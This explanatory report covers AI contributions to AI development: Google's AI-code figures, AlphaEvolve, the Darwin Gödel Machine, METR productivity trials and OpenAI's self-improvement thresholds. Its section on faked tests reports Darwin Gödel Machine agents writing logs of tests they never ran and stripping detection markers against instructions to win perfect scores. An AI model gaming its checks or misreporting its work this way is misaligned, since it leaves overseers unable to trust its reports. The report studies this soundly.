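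With code completion, a developer accepted or rejected a line or a function they had just been thinking about. An agent instead delivers a finished change, possibly to several files, that it has already tested. Each decision now covers much more code, and the developer has seen much less of how it was written.

This took AI to the second rung, and the third was close. Agents work best with a goal that a program can check, such as passing a test or shortening a running time. An agent that can fix a bug in a charting library can therefore also try to speed up a training program, which means running experiments in AI research. In May 2025, three months after the release of Claude Code, Claude Opus 4 made Anthropic's small training program about three times as fast on average. AI needed no new kind of tool to move from maintaining software to helping build its successors, which is one reason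 the change was easy to miss.

### Google's count

Google published figures for AI-written code throughout the change from code completion to agents. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call on 29 October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. Technology companies were under pressure to show that their spending on AI was paying off, and Fortune (2024) reported the figure as a sign of progress on productivity and savings. Less than seven weeks later, Eric Schmidt warned on television about self-improving systems.

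The share then rose quickly. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts it at around 30 per cent in 2025. It reached 50 per cent that autumn and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai gave the 75 per cent figure around the time of Cloud Next, Google's conference for its cloud-computing customers, and both customers and investors had reason to welcome a high number.

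Kanchwala describes the 75 per cent as new code that AI generated and engineers approved. That covers both half a line an engineer accepted while typing and a whole program an agent wrote and tested. The mix had probably changed a good deal by 2026, when Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic" and described engineers supervising teams of agents. If so, the 2024 figure of a quarter and the 2026 figure of three-quarters refer to rather different kinds of work.

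The share also does not show whether Google was producing more software. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 33, a quarter of the total. If AI adds 300 lines instead, its share rises to three-quarters and the total triples, from 133 lines to 400. But the share would rise just as much if the total stayed at 133 and the engineer's part fell to 33. The share does not show how much AI contributed to Google's next AI model either, because the company's new code includes work on search, maps, phones and other products.

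Other companies' figures are even harder to compare, because some cover new code, some cover code that reached customers, and some cover any work in which AI helped. In May 2026 the technology site TechSpot described "a bragging-rights fight" over who had the most AI-written code. Microsoft's chief executive had said 20 to 30 per cent for some of the company's projects, Snap claimed more than 65 per cent, and the financial company Chime said its share had gone from 29 to 84 per cent in four months. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025, a broader measure than Google's.

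By October 2026, Pichai was saying that the share of AI-written code no longer meant much at Google, which now tracked productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). In a podcast interview recorded after the release of Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, he said that the rate at which Google's developers had to undo changes to their code had fallen by about a third within four weeks of the release, according to a Chinese account of the interview (龙, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*).

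In the same interview, Pichai said recursive self-improvement was one reason for Google to keep building the most capable models, since each generation now helps develop the next. He described the present as a transitional stage in which AI agents and human researchers work together, still far from a process running beyond human control.

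## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025

In May 2025 two groups published AI systems that contributed to their own development. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Japanese company Sakana AI, rewrote its own code.

### How AlphaEvolve works

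AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, searches for better programs by a process modelled on evolution. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The starting program can be crude. The software then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier versions, with a few others as inspiration.
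2. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model replies with an edit, in the form of passages to find and text to replace them with.
4. The software applies the edit, and the evaluation function scores the new program.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most edits and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better edits. A full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve runs easy tests first to eliminate weak candidate programs early. It also keeps aVariety of programs in its database, because a search that edits only the current best program can get stuck.

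In AlphaEvolve, an evaluation function judges the model's attempts, so the model does not have to judge them itself, which Codex did badly. Most of the model's suggestions can be bad as long as a few are good. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results, the search did worse on both problems they tried.

The team applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969, required.

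### Faster training and fuller data centres

Training a model largely means multiplying big tables of numbers. A small program called a kernel does this on the chip by cutting each table into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the table's shape and the chip's memory. Engineers used to spend months writing rules for choosing the tile size. The AlphaEvolve team collected table shapes from real use, searched for a rule that minimised running time on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. Within days they had a rule that made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

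The second figure is much smaller because of Amdahl's law. A 23 per cent speed-up removes about 19 per cent of the kernel's running time. If that shortened total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel originally accounted for only about 5 per cent of it.

In Google's data centres, a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula, a few lines long, for ranking the machines that could take each new job. The team developed it in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across Google. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The team chose it over a system trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug the formula.

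AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32 per cent speedup in a kernel used to run trained models. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, though other design software had independently found the same problem.

All of this work is on the third rung of the ladder, where AI runs experiments towards a goal that people have set. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, a person defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". Defining the "what" can be a large part of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is also of little use for problems that no program can score.

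### An agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible for most changes to real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

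A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which contains the prompts, tools and workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the program. The model that rewrote it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept the same weights throughout. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads logs of its performance on coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

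After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were sensible but ordinary, such as viewing a file by line numbers, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the leading human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the best closed ones.

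Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed. In one, the first agent made all the changes, even after better agents had been produced. Scores rose early on but soon levelled off. This is the most important comparison for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better agents were also better at making further changes. Another version, which had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, made very little progress on SWE-bench. A third always modified the highest-scoring agent and reached 39.7 per cent. The full system did better partly because it could build on agents that had scored below their parents, and the best agent had two such ancestors.

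The team then tested the finished agents with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot had a much smaller advantage with that model, scoring 36.8 per cent against the original's 35.6. Zhang and colleagues took both results as evidence that the improvements were general, but the Polyglot result hardly supports that.

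The Darwin Gödel Machine only partly meets Yudkowsky's condition for a self-improving AI. It can change its program, but its model stays fixed, like the human brain in his argument.

### Faked tests and missing markers

Some of the agents cheated. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, one wrote a log showing that it had run and passed its tests, when it had not run any. The log then became part of the model's context, so the model went on as if its changes had passed.

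The researchers tried to use the system to fix this. They put special markers in the agents' output to detect invented tool use, and rewarded agents for avoiding it. Many agents found real solutions, but some removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and one of these received a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies only on an agent's score to meet Minsky's requirement of recognising an improvement, so an agent that can alter the evidence behind its score can raise it without improving. AlphaEvolve is less exposed to this kind of tampering because it can edit only the parts of a program that people have marked, but a badly designed evaluation function would still produce misleading scores.

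### When feedback runs away

How far such a loop can go depends on how much of each gain comes back. Suppose a first improvement brings a gain *g*, and every gain causes a further gain *k* times its size in the next round. The total is

g + kg + k²g + k³g + … = g/(1 − k)  when k is below 1.

This *k* is the same as the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If it is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. At exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

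The table shows what the formula gives for AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in training time if each round takes three months. That length is an assumption, based on Novikov and colleagues' statement that the feedback loop is "on the order of months".

| *k* | Sum of all the gains | Time until training takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 per cent | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | Never |
| 0.9 | 10 per cent | Never |
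| 1 | No limit | 69 rounds, or about 17 years |
| 1.1 | No limit | 22 rounds, or five and a half years |

The true *k* for this loop is unknown, but it was probably close to the top of the table. Training that takes 1 per cent less time allows about 1 per cent more training for the same money. If we generously assume that this makes the next AlphaEvolve 1 per cent better at finding savings, it would find a saving of 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The feedback would add a hundredth of the original gain, so *k* would be 0.01. For *k* to reach 1, the extra 1 per cent of training would have to double the saving AlphaEvolve finds.

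The same kernel can't supply many more rounds of improvement either. If it took up 5 per cent of training time, making it instant would save only that 5 per cent, so later gains have to come from other parts of the process. *k* can also change as easy improvements run out, an effect that economic models of returns to research are meant to capture.

AlphaEvolve works better with a better model, and Novikov and colleagues suggested training future models on what it finds. This could be a stronger form of feedback because it would improve the model directly, rather than only making its training cheaper. They called the gains so far "moderate".

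The Darwin Gödel Machine completed its rounds much faster, running 80 in two weeks, and its comparison runs suggest that *k* was above zero. But a benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, and better tools can improve a fixed model's performance only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues left for future work the larger step of having an agent rewrite its own training program and produce a new model.

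### Reception

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve was "accelerating AI performance and research velocity". Much of the response concerned money and science. VentureBeat put the millions saved in computing costs in the headline of *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, but also suggested that AlphaEvolve's most impressive result was improving the systems behind it. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on AI scientists, called the paper "quite spectacular".

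Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards self-improving AI, and hoped it would bring the benefits of AI sooner. They warned that if benchmarks missed properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. Other researchers began trying to improve the method.

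### Successors by late 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on AlphaEvolve's first year, says that Google engineers routinely used the system in designing the next generation of AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache (a small, fast memory), work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a far bigger gain than Gemini's 1 per cent, but the report gives no new figure for Gemini. Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) in a post they later updated.

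The method also spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents at Google worked on quantum algorithms and cut the computation required for a simulation of nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. Shirobokov had also worked on AlphaEvolve.

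Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine tackled two of its weaknesses, the first of which was how it chose which agents to develop. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Their system instead judges an agent by how well its descendants do (see the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). It beat earlier self-improving agents with less computing, and one of its agents matched the best human-designed ones on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

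The second weakness was that the agents could not change the procedure for deciding what to improve next, which people had written. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. They let agents evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a robot. They then applied the evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the procedures held fixed for 50 rounds, the evolved ones produced graders with a median score of 0.63, while the original produced graders that scored zero. The gap overstates the difference in skill, since the starting agent scored zero only because it failed to give its answers in the required format.

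When the agents could keep rewriting their improvement procedures for 200 rounds, the advantage nearly disappeared. Agents with a head start reached 0.64 and those without reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If *k* is above 1, a head start should grow, although gains get harder as scores rise. The team wrote that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

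## The forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code

On 10 March 2025, two months before Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Journalists were still checking the forecast the following year.

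Amodei was answering a question about jobs, and his answer did not mention AI research. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), includes a qualification that later accounts often left out. Programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. Amodei thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had these tasks to do, though he expected AI to take over the tasks eventually. The forecast was therefore about the second rung of the ladder, where AI writes the program and people specify and review it.

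Amodei also did not specify whose code he meant. Three days later Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90 per cent of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. The article described technology leaders as "sounding the alarm" about programmers' jobs, not about AI improving itself.

### Checking the forecast at Anthropic

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, The Information published a column titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. The check was very informal, but a start-up founder the reporters interviewed also doubted that the forecast held for code in general. He could believe 90 per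 cent for the visible parts of websites and apps but thought the share was much lower for the software behind them.

Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes him as saying that September that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude". He then told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

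Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examined these statements in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote about 90 per cent of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and that the company average was about 50 per cent. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 than to 50 per cent if the count included all code of any use, such as single-use scripts.

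Greenblatt based his estimate of 50 per cent on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought the forecast had probably failed even if read charitably as applying only to Anthropic, and expected it to come true there between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. He pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and asked Anthropic to publish a precisely defined figure. He also thought that people often misread Amodei, for example by ignoring the "may".

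Higher figures came in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code by hand for more than two months. Cherny had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He put the share of code written by AI in the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson gave lower figures of 70 to 90 per cent for the whole company and about 90 per cent for Claude Code's own code. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as Roon also claimed 100 per cent for his own work.

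That same week, Fortune (2026) called the forecast "largely true" for Anthropic. Its example was Claude Cowork, which Claude had written almost completely, but one new product is weak evidence of a company's average. The spokesperson's range only just reached 90 per cent, four months after the forecast's deadline, and the company's figure for May 2026 was "more than 80 per cent". If the forecast has come true for Anthropic as a whole, it did so late, as Greenblatt expected.

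### The share at other companies

*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) gives figures from DX, which measures developers' productivity. DX asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. The average estimate was 27.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22 per cent in the previous quarter. Among daily AI users, it was 30.8 per cent. Reock had expected a larger rise after the much stronger models of late 2025, and suggested that most teams had not yet changed how they worked.

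Developers may misjudge how much of their code AI writes. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, avoided this problem by training a program to recognise AI-written code. For examples of human code, they mostly used Python functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given a human function and an AI function, the program would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 per cent of the time.

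The team applied the classifier to open-source projects on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1 per cent of American contributors' Python functions in December 2024. The share was 24.3 per cent in Germany and 11.7 per cent in China. These figures predate Claude Code and cover only Python code in public projects, so they do not conflict with DX's lower figure for companies a year later.

By October 2026, a survey by the programming-tools company JetBrains had put the AI-generated share of new code at 47 per cent (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). EconoTimes wrote that month that nobody had measured the share for the whole industry. None of these figures is close to 90 per cent, so the forecast was wrong about code in general.

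### What counts as AI-written code

Greenblatt's two estimates for Anthropic, about 50 per cent and probably nearer 90, could both be right because they cover different code. The table shows how much the choice of which code to count matters for an imaginary team that merges 1,000 lines in one week, 500 from AI and 500 from people. Each row after the first changes one rule and keeps the others.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI's share |
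|---|---|---|
| Merged lines only | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Characters instead of lines, if AI's lines average 45 characters and people's 30 | 22,500 of 37,500 | 60% |
| AI also gets credit for 200 lines that it suggested and people then edited | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| The count includes a 1,000-line file that an agent produced by running a standard tool | 1,500 of 2,000 | 75% |
| The count includes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all from AI | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90% |

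Even with access to the code, it is hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix AI-written and human-written code and do not always disclose their use of AI. Automatically generated files are also hard to attribute, because neither a person nor a model composes them. Ordinary tools have long produced such files, for example to list every outside package a program needs, and they can be thousands of lines long.

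Greenblatt counted merged code, but not synthetic training data or code that models produce during their own training. He included code that people would not have bothered to write themselves, such as web pages for viewing the results of an experiment. AI makes this kind of code very easy to produce, so AI's share of merged code can rise a lot while the team does its existing work much as before.

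Some estimates count pull requests or commits (saved changes) rather than lines. Agents started more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to GitHub's annual report, as cited in Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request can change one line or thousands, and a reviewer can reject it. METR had earlier put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4 per cent. That figure covers one product and probably misses AI-written code that people committed under their own names.

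### Why share is not speed

Even an exact share would not show how much faster the work goes. As a formula, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding takes 16 hours of an engineer's 40-hour week (*p* = 0.4) and becomes 8 times faster (*s* = 8). The coding then takes 2 hours and the other work still takes 24, so the same week's work takes 26 hours. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.4/8), or about 1.54. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 24 hours would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

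| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

A 90 per cent share of the code does not make *s* equal to 10 either, because someone has to instruct the AI and check its work. Suppose a program used to take 10 hours to write. An engineer now writes a tenth of it by hand in one hour and spends five hours instructing the AI and checking its code, for a total of six hours. Coding is only 1.67 times faster, and if it was 40 per cent of the job, the whole job is about 1.19 times faster.

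Greenblatt guessed that if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, engineers' productivity would less than double, partly because much of the extra code would have little value. A reader, who would have been surprised by a less than fourfold gain, objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. They disagreed about how long checking the code takes and how much the extra code is worth.

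Evidence from ordinary companies supports Greenblatt's side. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools early, later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines added by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. But the companies did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Code review had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

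O'Reilly reports a similar pattern at CircleCI, which runs automated tests on new code. Its customers' test runs rose by 59 per cent, while activity on the main version of the code fell by 7 per cent for the median team. Daniotti and colleagues found that using AI for 30 per cent of functions was associated with only 2.4 per cent more commits. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites a figure of 3.6 per cent from the same research.

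### When the amount of code grows

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, only faster. If every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, code can grow no faster than the number of projects. If coding is 40 per cent of the work, the amount of code can rise to at most 1.67 times its previous level. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, which is above that limit.

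Kwa (2026), by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, works out what the eightfold rise could mean. It assumes that coding originally took half of researchers' time, which puts the strict limit at 2. An eightfold rise is then impossible unless researchers have started doing more coding for each unit of other work. They might, for instance, run a quick experiment where they would once have spent a day thinking. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model in which more code can partly make up for less of everything else:

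uplift = *M*^*β*

*M* is how many times more code people produce, and *β* is the share of their time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding was 40 per cent of the work, the uplift is about 2.3. Both are higher than the Amdahl's law estimate of 1.54, which assumes that coding became eight times faster and that people did not change their mix of work.

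The estimated uplift depends little on how easily code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will spend less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. They will spend more time coding if it replaces other work well, and a smaller gain in speed is then enough. When Kwa allows AI to speed up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

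This reasoning assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor in the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Some code is also barely useful, and Kwa lists examples from METR itself, such as a program that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also write more code because it has become fun.

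Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Overall progress would speed up by less. Kwa cites a formula by Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes AI research about 1.8 times as fast.

### METR's 2025 trial

A randomised trial can measure speed without counting code. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were popular, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

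Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, using AI to write longer code or split one job into several could not make them look more productive. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and received $150 an hour. The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each.

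Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed that it had shortened it by 20 per cent. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They did not conclude that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would slow people down.

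The models in the trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is a finding about early 2025. The gap between developers' estimates and the measured results may last longer. Developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious with any productivity figure based on self-reports.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the returning developers runs from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

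Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they might have to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote that he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI would have helped most on the tasks they held back, so the trial probably underestimated its effect. Some participants also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

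Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, so it was unclear how many hours to count toward each. Measuring the time spent on one task misses the benefit of running several agents at once.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), gives some support to METR's explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent over the whole sample and 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to help substantially. If developers held back more of these tasks than others, the measured average would be too low. But 12 per cent is modest, and the reanalysis can't show how AI affected tasks that never entered the trial.

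METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the new data suggested that recent models speed developers up materially, but the February post called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had grown since early 2025. METR considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same task. It tried the same-task approach in its November 2026 pilot with two Claude models.

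METR also tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treated these figures as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain, because people choose to use an agent where it saves the most time, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

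METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two can differ because someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day works much faster, but the chart may add little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR found public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

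## GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent it described as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". In a safety assessment published the same day, OpenAI placed the model below the first of the two levels at which its policy treats self-improvement as a danger.

### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

The word "itself" refers to several versions of one model. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), staff used early versions to improve the training of later ones and to support their release. Claude also helps to build its successor at Anthropic, but here the successor was a later version of the same model. The post often credits "Codex", which is also the name of the product, so an older model may have done some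 of the work.

The table places each task on the ladder of involvement.

| Stage | What the model did | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitored and debugged the training run, and tracked patterns in it | 3 |
| Training | Analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes | 3, or the edge of 4 |
| Training | Built applications for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones | 2 |
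| Testing | Devised a measure of how much work the model got done per turn, applied it to all the session logs and reported the result | 3, with a little of 4 |
| Testing | Built data pipelines and charts with a data scientist, and summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes | 2 to 3 |
| Release | Optimised the harness, the ordinary program around the model | 3 |
| Release | Found bugs in how the harness presented text to the model, and worked out why the system so rarely reused stored results | 3 |
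| Release | Adjusted the number of GPUs as user traffic rose and fell | None, since this runs a finished model |

The example closest to research began when a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users replied positively or negatively, and how far each task had progressed. It concluded that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn. The model designed this measurement, but a person had asked the question. The model was also assessing its own performance with crude rules, and OpenAI's post gives no figures from the model's report.

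OpenAI wrote that such tasks added up to a "powerful acceleration" of its teams, and that many of its researchers and engineers said their jobs had changed fundamentally in two months. It did not publish a measurement of the acceleration. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time was small, but Google DeepMind had measured it. Staff impressions are weaker evidence than measurements, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

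Some headlines said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar work, such as debugging and managing deployments. The comparison holds for most of the tasks in the table, but debugging a training run is different because it directly affects how capable the next model is.

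### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI (2023) first published its safety framework in December 2023 as a trial version, calling it a "living document" for tracking catastrophic risks. One category, "Model Autonomy", grouped a model's ability to speed up AI research with its ability to act for long periods without direction, copy itself and resist shutdown.

In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split up an older category. One part, AI self-improvement, became one of three "tracked" categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests for these before major releases and has to prepare safeguards for them. The other two parts of the old category became subjects for further research. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could have severe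 consequences that are hard to predict.

The category has two levels:

- **High**: the model has the same impact as giving "every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- **Critical**: the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that is better than any human research scientist. The other is that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it would have in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

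OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. At the Critical pace, that step would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI's High threshold is a stricter version of Solomonoff's condition that a machine can usefully work on improving itself. Its Critical threshold goes further than Bostrom's crossover, if doubling the pace of progress counts as the crossover.

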